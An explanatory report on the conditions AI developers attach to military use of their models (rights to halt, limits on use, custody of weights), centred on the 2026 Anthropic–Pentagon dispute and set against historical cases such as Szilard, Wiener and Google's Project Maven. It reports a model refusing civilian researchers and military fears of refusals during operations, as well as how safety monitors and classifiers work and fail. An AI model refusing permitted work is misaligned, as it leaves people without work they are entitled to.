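# Developers' conditions on military use of AI: rights to halt, limits on use, and custody of models and data

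## What conditions can a developer put on military use of its AI?

The *developer* of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, meaning the firm or scientist who built it and supplies it, can attach conditions when supplying it to an armed force. The developer may reserve a *right to halt*, which is a legal power to end or suspend supply. It may ask for a *use restriction*, a contract term that forbids the customer to use the system for a stated purpose. It may also seek *custody*, meaning physical and administrative control of the system, the data it handles and the software around it. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) has accepted some conditions of this kind and fought others.

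The subject became a public conflict in the United States on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, a US developer that had refused to drop two use restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to exclude the firm from military supply. Anthropic sued. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that a federal district court in California ruled for the firm in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld a parallel exclusion in September. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse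 (2026) still expected the court to grant the request.

### Models, weights and the safety stack

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which learn patterns in language from very large datasets well enough to produce human-like answers. With access to other software, they can also act as agents, carrying out a series of steps with little supervision. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. US defence and intelligence agencies have reportedly used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

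Training a model produces a long list of numbers called its *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes deployed copies of Anthropic's model, Claude, as static, so updating one means that Anthropic trains a new model and the customer replaces the old one with it.

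Developers protect against misuse at several points, and the court describes three layers in the commercial version of Claude. First, training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions, and so to decline some requests. Second, separate software watches traffic in real time and can sometimes step in. This is the *safety stack*, the classifiers, filters and monitoring that run around a model and can flag or block requests. Third, users must accept a usage policy to get access. Trained behaviour stays with the model's weights wherever they go, but whoever operates the safety stack controls it. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

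### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Armed forces buy AI through procurement systems designed mainly for hardware. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the usual cycle into six phases: the buyer assesses its needs, writes technical requirements, invites offers, evaluates them and negotiates, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the outcome. With AI, these phases tend to overlap and repeat. A developer's conditions become legally binding at the contracting stage, because the contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which risks and failures.

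The developer might not be a party to the main contract. A *prime contractor* holds the contract with the government and may supply another firm's model inside its own product. The Pentagon can also use an *other transaction agreement*, which the two sides negotiate outside most standard procurement rules, often for prototypes.

A model can reach military users through several companies, as Claude did when it first entered classified work. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis firm and long-standing government contractor, announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform. Palantir hosted the model in its own secure environment, with support from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Analysts therefore used Claude through Palantir's software, and Anthropic's usage policy bound Palantir, which had agreed to it. If an analyst's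 agency broke the policy, Anthropic's most direct recourse would have been against Palantir.

Security accreditation determines which networks a model may be used on. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and level 6 covers information up to secret, as the Washington Examiner explains in *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Level 7 is only semi-official, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

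By May 2026 the War Department had announced agreements of this kind with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks "for lawful operational use", although some of the firms were still settling the details of their contracts. According to the same announcement, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, in five months.

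The military can use a developer's model in two ways. Either the developer or its agent keeps running the model and the military sends requests to it, or the military or a contractor receives a copy and runs it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The paper is about weights released to the public, whereas classification rules and contracts still limit who may pass on a copy held on a secret network. But the developer's own position is much the same in both cases, because it cannot monitor or switch off a copy it cannot reach.

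### The three conditions in practice

A right to halt can be narrow or wide. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims a narrow right to terminate the contract if the government violates its terms, as with any other contract. A wider right would let a developer leave for any reason after giving notice. Both rights are separate from the technical ability to turn a system off. A developer that turns a system off without the right to do so breaches its contract. If it has the right but not the technical ability, it can end its support and refuse to supply the next model, but the copy already delivered will keep working until the customer removes it.

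Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work included use restrictions. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lethal autonomous warfare refers to the use of weapons that, in the Pentagon's definition, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The Pentagon prefers an *any-lawful-use clause*, also written "all lawful uses", which lets the government use the system for any purpose the law allows.

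The simplest condition on custody is that the developer does not hand over the model's weights. OpenAI limits its classified deployment to the cloud and does not place its models on edge devices, the computers carried in the field or aboard a vehicle or weapon. Custody can also be split, with the developer keeping the model and the customer keeping its prompts and documents private. A military with secrets to protect has good reason to want at least that protection.

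The conditions depend on one another. A right to terminate for breach is of little use to a developer that never learns of the breach, and it will seldom learn of one on a network it cannot see into. To enforce limits on use or exercise a right to halt, a developer needs custody of the model, or at least some view of how the customer uses it.

### Four ways to back a condition

A developer can back a condition with a contract term, which costs nothing to run and gives the developer a legal claim if the customer breaks it. But the term depends on the customer's good faith and on somebody discovering any breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit": the firm could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

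A developer can instead build the limit into the technology, through the model's training or through the safety stack. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack and can run and update classifiers to check for itself that the customer respects its limits. This is the company's own account, and few outsiders can inspect the arrangement. Technical limits can also fail. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although safeguards were improving. And a classifier works from the text of a request, which may reveal little about its purpose. For example, a request to match two lists of names and addresses could serve a payroll audit or a surveillance programme.

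People can supply some of that missing context. OpenAI's agreement provides for security-cleared engineers to work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These staff may notice a harmful use even when each line looks innocent on its own. It is less clear how much they can do about it, because OpenAI does not describe any power for them to stop a task, and secrecy rules limit what they can tell colleagues who lack a clearance.

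A developer's ownership structure affects how the developer itself behaves. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. It argued in the litigation that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Such a structure can make it easier for managers to turn down a lucrative contract and harder for investors to object, but it gives the firm no power over a customer that already has the model.

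OpenAI argues that several kinds of safeguards together protect better than a usage policy alone. That seems right in general, but safeguards can only enforce limits the parties have agreed on, so even strong ones cannot make up for a use restriction that the contract leaves out.

### Why a military resists

The military's first objection is that commanders plan around the tools they have, so a tool that a supplier can withdraw weakens the plan. According to an unnamed source whom Fox News cited in *Pentagon audit*, Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to telling the military it could not use a particular aircraft for a mission. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the judges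 found that fear reasonable. They had before them an example of Claude declining to answer researchers at a civilian agency.

The strength of the objection depends on the condition. It is serious against a safety stack that the developer controls, because a filter can block a legitimate request at a bad moment. It is weaker against a contract term alone, which doesn't block any requests. If the military runs its own copy, the developer cannot shut it down remotely, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training, and the military still depends on the developer for the next version. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit gave weight to this continuing influence, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

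The other objection is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint are accountable to the public for the use of force, while a software firm's executives are not. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Google's agreement with the Pentagon reflects the same concern, since it denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). From the military's side, a company that forbids certain uses is second-guessing a system that already has lawyers, a chain of command and oversight by Congress. There is also a practical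 difficulty, since a force with eight suppliers might have to work with eight different lists of forbidden uses.

A government that objects to a developer's conditions can do more than refuse to sign a contract. A *supply chain risk designation* is a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. The *Defense Production Act*, a 1950 law, lets the president require firms to accept defence orders and give them priority. The Pentagon is also the federal government's largest technology buyer, and Axios observes in *AI policy's new power center* that its requirements can become de facto rules for the industry.

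### Why a developer asks

Developers' first argument for setting conditions is their knowledge of their own systems. Language models can give answers their makers did not intend or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the firm's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that it was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations. The military can reply that it tests models for itself, but it may not test them well enough. Goussac and Boulanin argue that procurement authorities need to be able to check suppliers' claims independently, and they list the technical literacy this requires among the unsolved problems. Judging whether a model is fit for a mission takes both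 the developer's greater knowledge of the model and the military's greater knowledge of the mission.

Conscience is a separate reason, and it leads to a different kind of limit. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Amodei allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but held that present models were not dependable enough to power them. A better model could in principle remove that objection, so a military can hope to answer it with test results. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights, which a more capable model would make worse. A military can offer legal assurances in response, but Amodei complained that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and a developer who believes that will not be much reassured by a promise of lawful use.

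Liability is also a reason for developers to restrict use. Contracts assign responsibility for failures, and a supplier that accepts every lawful use may be held responsible for uses it never tested. A written restriction gives the customer notice that the developer does not consider the system fit for a given task, which would help the developer if someone later blamed it for the result.

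## Did earlier scientists and firms keep control of what they gave to the military?

Earlier scientists and firms mostly lost control of what they gave to the military. The physicists who started the American atomic bomb project tried to influence its course through patents, reports and petitions, but the government did not answer them before it bombed two Japanese cities. The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused in 1947 to share a missile-related paper, but the government already owned it. The AI company DeepMind reportedly sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that its technology would not be put to military use, and in 2025 Google withdrew its own public pledge against weapons. The few who succeeded made their demands while an institution still needed something from them.

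### Szilard's patents and his threat to publish

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases two more, which strike other atoms in turn. He applied for a British patent the next year. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he wanted to keep the idea from becoming public and could do so only by assigning the patent to the government. The British Admiralty took it without paying him, and it stayed secret until 1949. People sometimes mistake it for a patent on the atomic bomb, but Wellerstein points out in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard did not yet know whether any material could sustain such a reaction.

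In 1940 Leo Szilard, by then in New York, threatened to publish his research to make the US government act. He had calculated that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction. In October 1939 a government committee had promised a little money for experiments, but he then heard nothing for months. Szilard sent a paper with his calculations to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay it. He proposed to Albert Einstein that they tell the government the paper would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action themselves. An adviser forwarded Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt in March, and the committee met again in April with Szilard present. The promised $6,000 arrived that spring, and the journal never printed the paper.

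The threat seems to have worked because Szilard held an unpublished result that the government had reason to keep secret. But he was asking officials to start work on the bomb, which is easier than asking them to hold back, and he gained no say in what followed. In June the committee's chairman dissolved its technical group, partly because Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi were not US citizens. Secrecy rules later stopped the chemist Harold Urey from talking to them about how to prepare uranium-235, one of the two materials used in the first bombs.

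Szilard and Fermi had invented the first nuclear reactor. According to Wellerstein, Szilard also tried to use his legal ownership of such inventions to gain influence over the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, told him to sign over his patent rights or leave. Szilard signed because he thought he could do little from outside. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project's work in 1947, later reminded him that he had settled with the War Department in 1943 for $15,417.60. That sum covered inventions he had made before 1 November 1940, when Columbia University put him on its payroll under a government contract.

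The government had set out to prevent this kind of bargaining. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed officials to control as much of the project as possible through patents, according to the Manhattan District's official history (1946). Many early research contracts contained a "long-form" clause, which let a contractor file for a patent, keep the title and give the government a licence. Officials renegotiated these contracts to a "short form" that let a government contracting officer decide who owned each invention, and they backdated the change to the start of each contract. By the end of 1946 the patent office had recorded 5,600 inventions. A few contractors, including du Pont and General Electric, obtained exceptions. The project needed the factories and engineers of these two large industrial firms, which probably helped them more than any argument about rights.

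Individual scientists who kept a patent claim could get money for it, but not a say in policy. The chemist Glenn Seaborg and his team had done most of their fundamental work on plutonium before they came under a government research contract, so the government did not automatically own that work. Wellerstein writes that the Atomic Energy Commission awarded each inventor $100,000 after about ten years of argument. *Slow Neutrons* traces a similar dispute over royalties for a process that Fermi had patented.

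France did better with its patents. In 1939 French scientists patented methods for controlling the energy of uranium and assigned them to a state research agency. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025), Groves complained that these patents gave France far more bargaining power than they justified. An allied government could press a claim in ways that Szilard, a recent immigrant on a government-funded salary, could not.

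### The Franck Report and the July petition

Szilard had urged the project because he feared a German bomb, but by the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat and that fear had gone. He arranged to put his concerns to Roosevelt, but the president died on 12 April. President Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. Szilard argued that using the bomb against Japan might start an arms race with Russia. Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and he thought a show of American strength might make Russia more manageable. The Army then accused Szilard of a security breach for handing Byrnes a secret document.

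Szilard worked at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where a committee under the physicist James Franck took up the question. Szilard recalled that the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, appointed the committee to calm the uproar over the Byrnes visit. The historical account *The Manhattan Project* instead traces the committee's report to a briefing Compton gave his staff on 2 June.

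In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. They argued, mainly on strategic grounds, that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. Safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, and few countries would trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. Even if no agreement was possible, they thought it better to delay the arms race while the United States built up its stockpile.

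The committee had expertise but nothing to withhold, because its laboratory had already done most of its work on the bomb. Four senior scientists who advised the government, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton, rejected the proposal, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). Franck and colleagues had also written that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone", but an Army censor changed the phrase so that it referred only to considerations of military tactics.

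Szilard then turned to a petition, which he meant as a moral protest because he no longer expected to change the decision. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he and 58 others asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war. Some colleagues wanted milder wording. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signatures and was dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

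Some scientists disagreed with them. Several chemists told Szilard that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took. Compton forwarded the petition with the results of a poll of 150 scientists, in which the most popular option was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, arguing that scientists had no business exerting that kind of political pressure. At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, military authorities stopped it from circulating as a security risk.

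The petition went through the officials it was meant to bypass, because Franck and others would sign only if it was sent through regular channels. Szilard had feared that officials would hold it until the war was over. Compton received it on 19 July and passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on 24 July. Nichols delivered it the next day to Groves, who kept it until 1 August. A messenger then took it to the office of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, citing a 1963 article in *Look* magazine, quote a memorandum in which an Army lieutenant explained that the petition went no further because the question of the bomb's use "had already been fully considered and settled by the proper authorities" and the president was out of the country.

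The museum says that Stimson was also in Europe when the petition arrived. That appears to be a mistake, because *Stimson Memorandum to Truman* is a cable he sent from Washington before 1 August, asking the president to approve a public statement about the bomb. The cable mentions the ultimatum that the Allies had recently issued to Japan at Potsdam. The ultimatum set out surrender terms, which partly met the petition's first request, but it was not prompted by the petition and did not mention the atomic bomb.

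The signers had little protection from the Army. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves wrote to Szilard's former employer in Britain that day, looking for evidence to use against Szilard, who was still collecting signatures. Two later lists in the project's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many left the project. The historian Gene Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum reports that few signers went on to work in the weapons industry, because some could not get a security clearance and others did not want to do that work.

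The scientists did much better after the war, when they could speak openly, Congress had not yet decided how to control atomic energy, and the government still wanted them to go on working. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department tried to rush a bill on the subject through Congress, and the House committee held one day of hearings and heard only the bill's supporters. Samuel Allison, a senior physicist, had already said publicly that if wartime secrecy continued he would give up atomic energy and study the colour of butterflies. Nichols flew to Chicago to ask the physicists to keep quiet for a while. But Szilard and the physicist Edward Condon went to Washington and lobbied cabinet members, senators and congressmen, while scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge organised against the bill. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

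### Leaving, refusing and exclusion

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the atomic bomb project. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had joined because he feared a German bomb, and that he asked to leave once he learned, late in 1944, that Germany had given up its effort. He could withhold only his own labour, and the project continued with the laboratory's many other physicists. The authorities let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his departure could not persuade others to follow.

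During the Second World War, Wiener developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). A researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper relevant to guided missiles. Wiener (1947) refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He cited the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence of how the government would use such knowledge. But he also told the researcher that the paper belonged to a government organisation, which was free to supply it.

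The refusal therefore could not keep the paper from the military, but Wiener could still withhold his future work. According to the quotation collection *Norbert Wiener*, he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* describes a wider decision to have nothing more to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public. One mathematician's absence could slow a field a little, but other people could still build missiles. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and added that Wiener himself recognised this.

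Oppenheimer kept working with the government, and for some years he had more influence than any of the others. He had directed Los Alamos, and after the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 that committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

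In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. After a hearing, it voted four to one on 29 June 1954 against restoring the clearance, one day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority based its decision on his character and his past associations with communists. The hearing board had also held his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, and many scientists saw the case as punishment for unwelcome advice. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022, finding that the process had been flawed. An adviser on secret work needs a clearance, which the institution he advises can take away, so Oppenheimer's influence lasted only as long as officials wanted to hear from him.

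### DeepMind's terms with Google

Private firms start from a stronger legal position because they own what they make. DeepMind, a London AI company founded in 2010, negotiated its sale to Google in January 2014, when Facebook had reportedly also been interested. Its founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology and a commitment that no one would use it for military purposes. Google accepted both conditions, according to press reports and later statements by the founders. It never published the contract or the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had any power or who could enforce the commitment.

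The founders later tried to get a firmer arrangement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, similar to those non-profits use. They argued that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.

By then DeepMind depended on its owner for money. In 2019 it lost about £477 million, and Google's parent company waived £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and most of the staff. Google also had a reasonable case for keeping control, since few owners would give it up after buying a company and paying its losses. The founders had bargained well while they still had a company to sell and other possible buyers, but after the sale they could only appeal to a promise that Google had made to itself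 as the new owner.

The no-military term also proved hard to apply once Google had built DeepMind's technology into its general products. Google's cloud business was selling AI services to armed forces, and *Time* reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

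The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to identify objects in drone video with AI, and Google joined as a subcontractor later that year. When employees learned of the work in early 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the system only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use.

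The employees had leverage because Google competed hard for AI engineers and the contract was small next to its other business. On 1 June 2018 the head of its cloud division told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Six days later Pichai published AI Principles under which Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", nor for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

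The pledge had some effect on which contracts Google sought, but none on the military's access to the technology. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Project Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir, and became one of the Pentagon's main AI programmes.

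The employees' position later weakened. Google rebuilt its military business and in 2022 won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped negotiate the no-military term in 2014, was one of two executives who signed the announcement. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

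That is a serious argument, and Hassabis may well have changed his mind as competition with China grew. But no customer or employee had a contractual right to enforce the pledge, so Google could delete it without anyone's permission, and did so before signing its 2026 agreement for classified Pentagon work.

### What the demands had behind them

In these cases, control depended much more on having something the institution still needed than on getting a promise. Szilard got a response in 1940, when he had an unpublished result, but none in July 1945, when the Army already had the bomb. DeepMind's founders won their terms before the sale and could not improve them afterwards. Google's employees ended one contract while the company feared losing them.

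Promises still had some value. Google's principles lasted more than six years and gave staff a published standard to hold the company to, and Google gave up at least one chance at a very large contract partly because of them. The company kept them while it saw more to gain from keeping them than from dropping them. A written promise that an outside party could sue to enforce might have lasted longer, but neither DeepMind's founders nor Google's staff are known to have had one.

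Leverage also achieves less than these successes might suggest. Wiener controlled his future papers, and Google's staff controlled Google's part in Maven, but neither could stop the military from getting similar work elsewhere. A refusal can prevent a use altogether only if whoever refuses is very hard to replace.

The nuclear comparison is misleading in several ways. The US government owned the bomb project's materials and most of its patents, and it could forbid the scientists to speak about their work. An AI developer today usually owns its model and can argue its case in public and in court. Szilard had neither advantage in 1945. The government was also the only possible customer for an atomic bomb, whereas an AI company that loses a Pentagon contract can still earn money from other customers, such as banks and hospitals.

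AI models are easier to copy than atomic bombs. Each new bomb required uranium or plutonium from enormous plants, and Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, even though those nations already knew the basic science. A customer can copy a model's weights in hours, so the developer can lose custody by delivering them once. After that, the developer can only withhold the next model, as Wiener could withhold his next paper, and withholding it matters only if the customer cannot get an equally good model from someone else.

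The decisions also differ. The petitioners of 1945 were trying to influence one decision, which a president could make knowing what was at stake. A military may send a language model thousands of requests a day, most of them routine, and no single official decides on them all.

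## Which military uses have developers tried to forbid, and in what words?

Developers who supply the US military have mostly tried to forbid two uses of their models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that pick and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each named both, but in different words. Anthropic forbade both whether or not the law allowed them. OpenAI's published contract language mostly forbids what US law or Pentagon policy already forbids, although the company added a stricter clause on surveillance within days of signing. Google reportedly agreed only that its models "should not" be used for these purposes without human oversight.

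The wording matters most when no law covers a use or when the law changes. Suppose a legislature allows the army to track its own citizens after the contract is signed. A contract that forbids such tracking outright would still bar the army from using the developer's system for it, but one that forbids only unlawful tracking would now permit it. A clause tied to the law can also become stricter if a new statute restricts tracking. Such a clause adds no limit beyond the law, but it has some value because an army that broke the law would also breach the contract, which might give the developer grounds to terminate.

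Drafters can partly avoid this problem by tying a clause to the law as it stood on a given date, so that a later repeal doesn't affect the clause. OpenAI says its contract works this way.

### The Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause

In his 9 January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

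In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) reads that last instruction as covering technical limits as well as contract terms. These limits include the filters around a model and the refusals it learned in training. On her reading, the Pentagon does not want to depend on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its developer's safety policy, even if the contract does not restrict use.

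Hegseth presented military AI as a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model follows human intentions). He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. That power matters to any developer whose limits refer to Pentagon policy, because officials can waive a policy much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

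The Constitution and the surveillance statutes still bind officials under an any-lawful-use clause, as Tillipman acknowledges. She objects that the government is usually the first to interpret the law when it wants to use a system, and often the only one. A developer that disagrees can use a dispute process, but the decision may come months or years after the use it objected to.

The same approach may spread to civilian agencies. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". Congress could narrow what counts as lawful. Committees in both chambers approved provisions on autonomous weapons in 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes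 final passage as uncertain.

### Anthropic's two limits and the policy around them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, forbids ordinary customers to design weapons or to write or run weapons software, including software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also forbids tracking people without their consent, and gives battlefield management as an example. An army could do little of its core work under those rules, so the policy allows Anthropic to agree different restrictions with a government customer if the company judges the contract and the safeguards adequate.

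Anthropic's first exceptions to its usage policy were narrow. They let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking or detecting covert influence campaigns. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example. According to that page, the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations" remain in force for government customers. When deciding on exceptions, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company and how much independent and democratic oversight it has.

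The Pentagon's terms were looser than the help page suggests, because they also allowed offensive cyber operations. When the Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use clause in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It kept the two that "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court quotes this wording from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute on this point. The full Pentagon policy is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it defines either phrase.

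On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He supported partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine, as well as lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He did not say how many people an agency would have to watch before its surveillance counted as "mass".

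The weapons limit is narrow under this definition. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. Anthropic's public policy forbids such targeting work, but the Pentagon terms seem to have allowed it as long as people decided what to strike.

### How much of the other contracts is public

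OpenAI published selected clauses on 28 February 2026 and an amendment on 2 March, but not the whole contract. As Tillipman points out, it also did not identify the type of agreement, which makes it hard to tell what remedies the company has. Readers cannot check OpenAI's statements about the unpublished parts against the contract itself.

The technology news site *The Information* first reported the terms of Google's classified agreement of April 2026. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the account of the agreement's limits to an anonymous source within the company. A wire report carried by CGTN (2026) quotes the main clause from *The Information*. The quoted wording could therefore be incomplete, and a definition elsewhere in the contract could change its meaning.

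Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose" language, but gives no contract text, so any of the four may have negotiated undisclosed exceptions. Sam Altman, chief executive of xAI's competitor OpenAI, told his staff that he assumed xAI would offer to do whatever the government wanted, but his guess is poor evidence of what xAI signed.

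### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's contract relies on the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander may exercise when deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people sometimes read it that way.

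Much of the directive is about testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. If the military later makes a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets, the weapon may need both approvals again.

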